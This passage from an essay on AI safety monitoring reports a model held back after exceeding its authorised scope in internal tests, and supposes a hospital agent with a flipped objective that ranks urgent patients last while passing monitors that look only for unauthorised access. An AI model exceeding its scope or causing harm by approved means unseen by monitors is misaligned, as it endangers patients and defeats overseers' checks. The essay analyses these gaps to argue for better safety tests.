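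The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was easier in one respect, because the model had not yet been released. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model held back for safety reasons. The tests were the sensor, and the decision not to release the model was the halt. A developer can take weeks over such a decision, provided the model is securely confined in the meantime. Withdrawing a model is harder once customers depend on it, and may come too late.

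However, a pre-release test detects only what it measures. This halt worked because OpenAI was looking for models that exceed their scope, and it had seen several by September.

### What the alarms do not look for

Most of these alarms detect an agent that goes where it shouldn't or takes actions nobody has authorized. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) extends this approach by using decoy credentials to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope. An openly inverted agent might set off such alarms, but like the hospital robot in an earlier section, it could also do great harm by approved means.

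Suppose the hospital also uses an agent to order its waiting list, and a flipped sign makes the agent put the most urgent patients last. The agent opens only the records it needs and changes only the order of the list, as it is meant to, so a monitor looking for unauthorised access or data theft would find nothing. A doctor who compared the agent's choices with her own would discover the fault after about 22 pairs of patients, if the agreement rates from the earlier sequential test applied.

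The reversed chatbot from the first section would be even less likely to set off OpenAI's new monitors during training, because OpenAI requires them for training in which models use tools, and a chatbot that only writes replies uses none. Ordinary tests of its answers would almost certainly expose a complete reversal before release, but not necessarily a partial one.

As of early December 2026, no developer or official institute appears to have published a routine test for inverted objectives or an alarm specifically for outcomes worse than extinction. The closest work is the internal monitors described earlier, which check for emergent misalignment, and Siren, which tests whether agents respect boundaries.

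Companies' formal lists of risks are broader but sort dangers differently. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An inverted objective would presumably count as loss of control, but that category also includes agents that are merely too eager, and a test for one is a poor test for the other. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally, so a sign flip during training could cause harm before the framework applied.

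The gap exists partly because developers learn mainly from what goes wrong. OpenAI built its new tests for the long-running model from that model's failures, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This method works well for common, survivable faults. Developers see new examples of overeager agents every month, but the best-known sign flip is seven years old and produced only obscene text.

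Developers can reasonably reply that their time is limited and overeager agents are breaking into real companies now. They may also think that general tests of honesty and harmlessness would catch any inversion large enough to matter, and they are probably right about a complete inversion. But the two sign checks described earlier, on the reward model's scores and the model's own choices, would take very little time, and developers could add the results to the safety documentation that OpenAI wants to require.

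An alarm for outcomes worse than extinction is harder to build, and its developers might keep it secret because describing such outcomes is dangerous. Such an alarm could therefore exist even though none has been published. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the lack of published sign checks, because publishing one would reveal only that good replies should score higher than bad ones.
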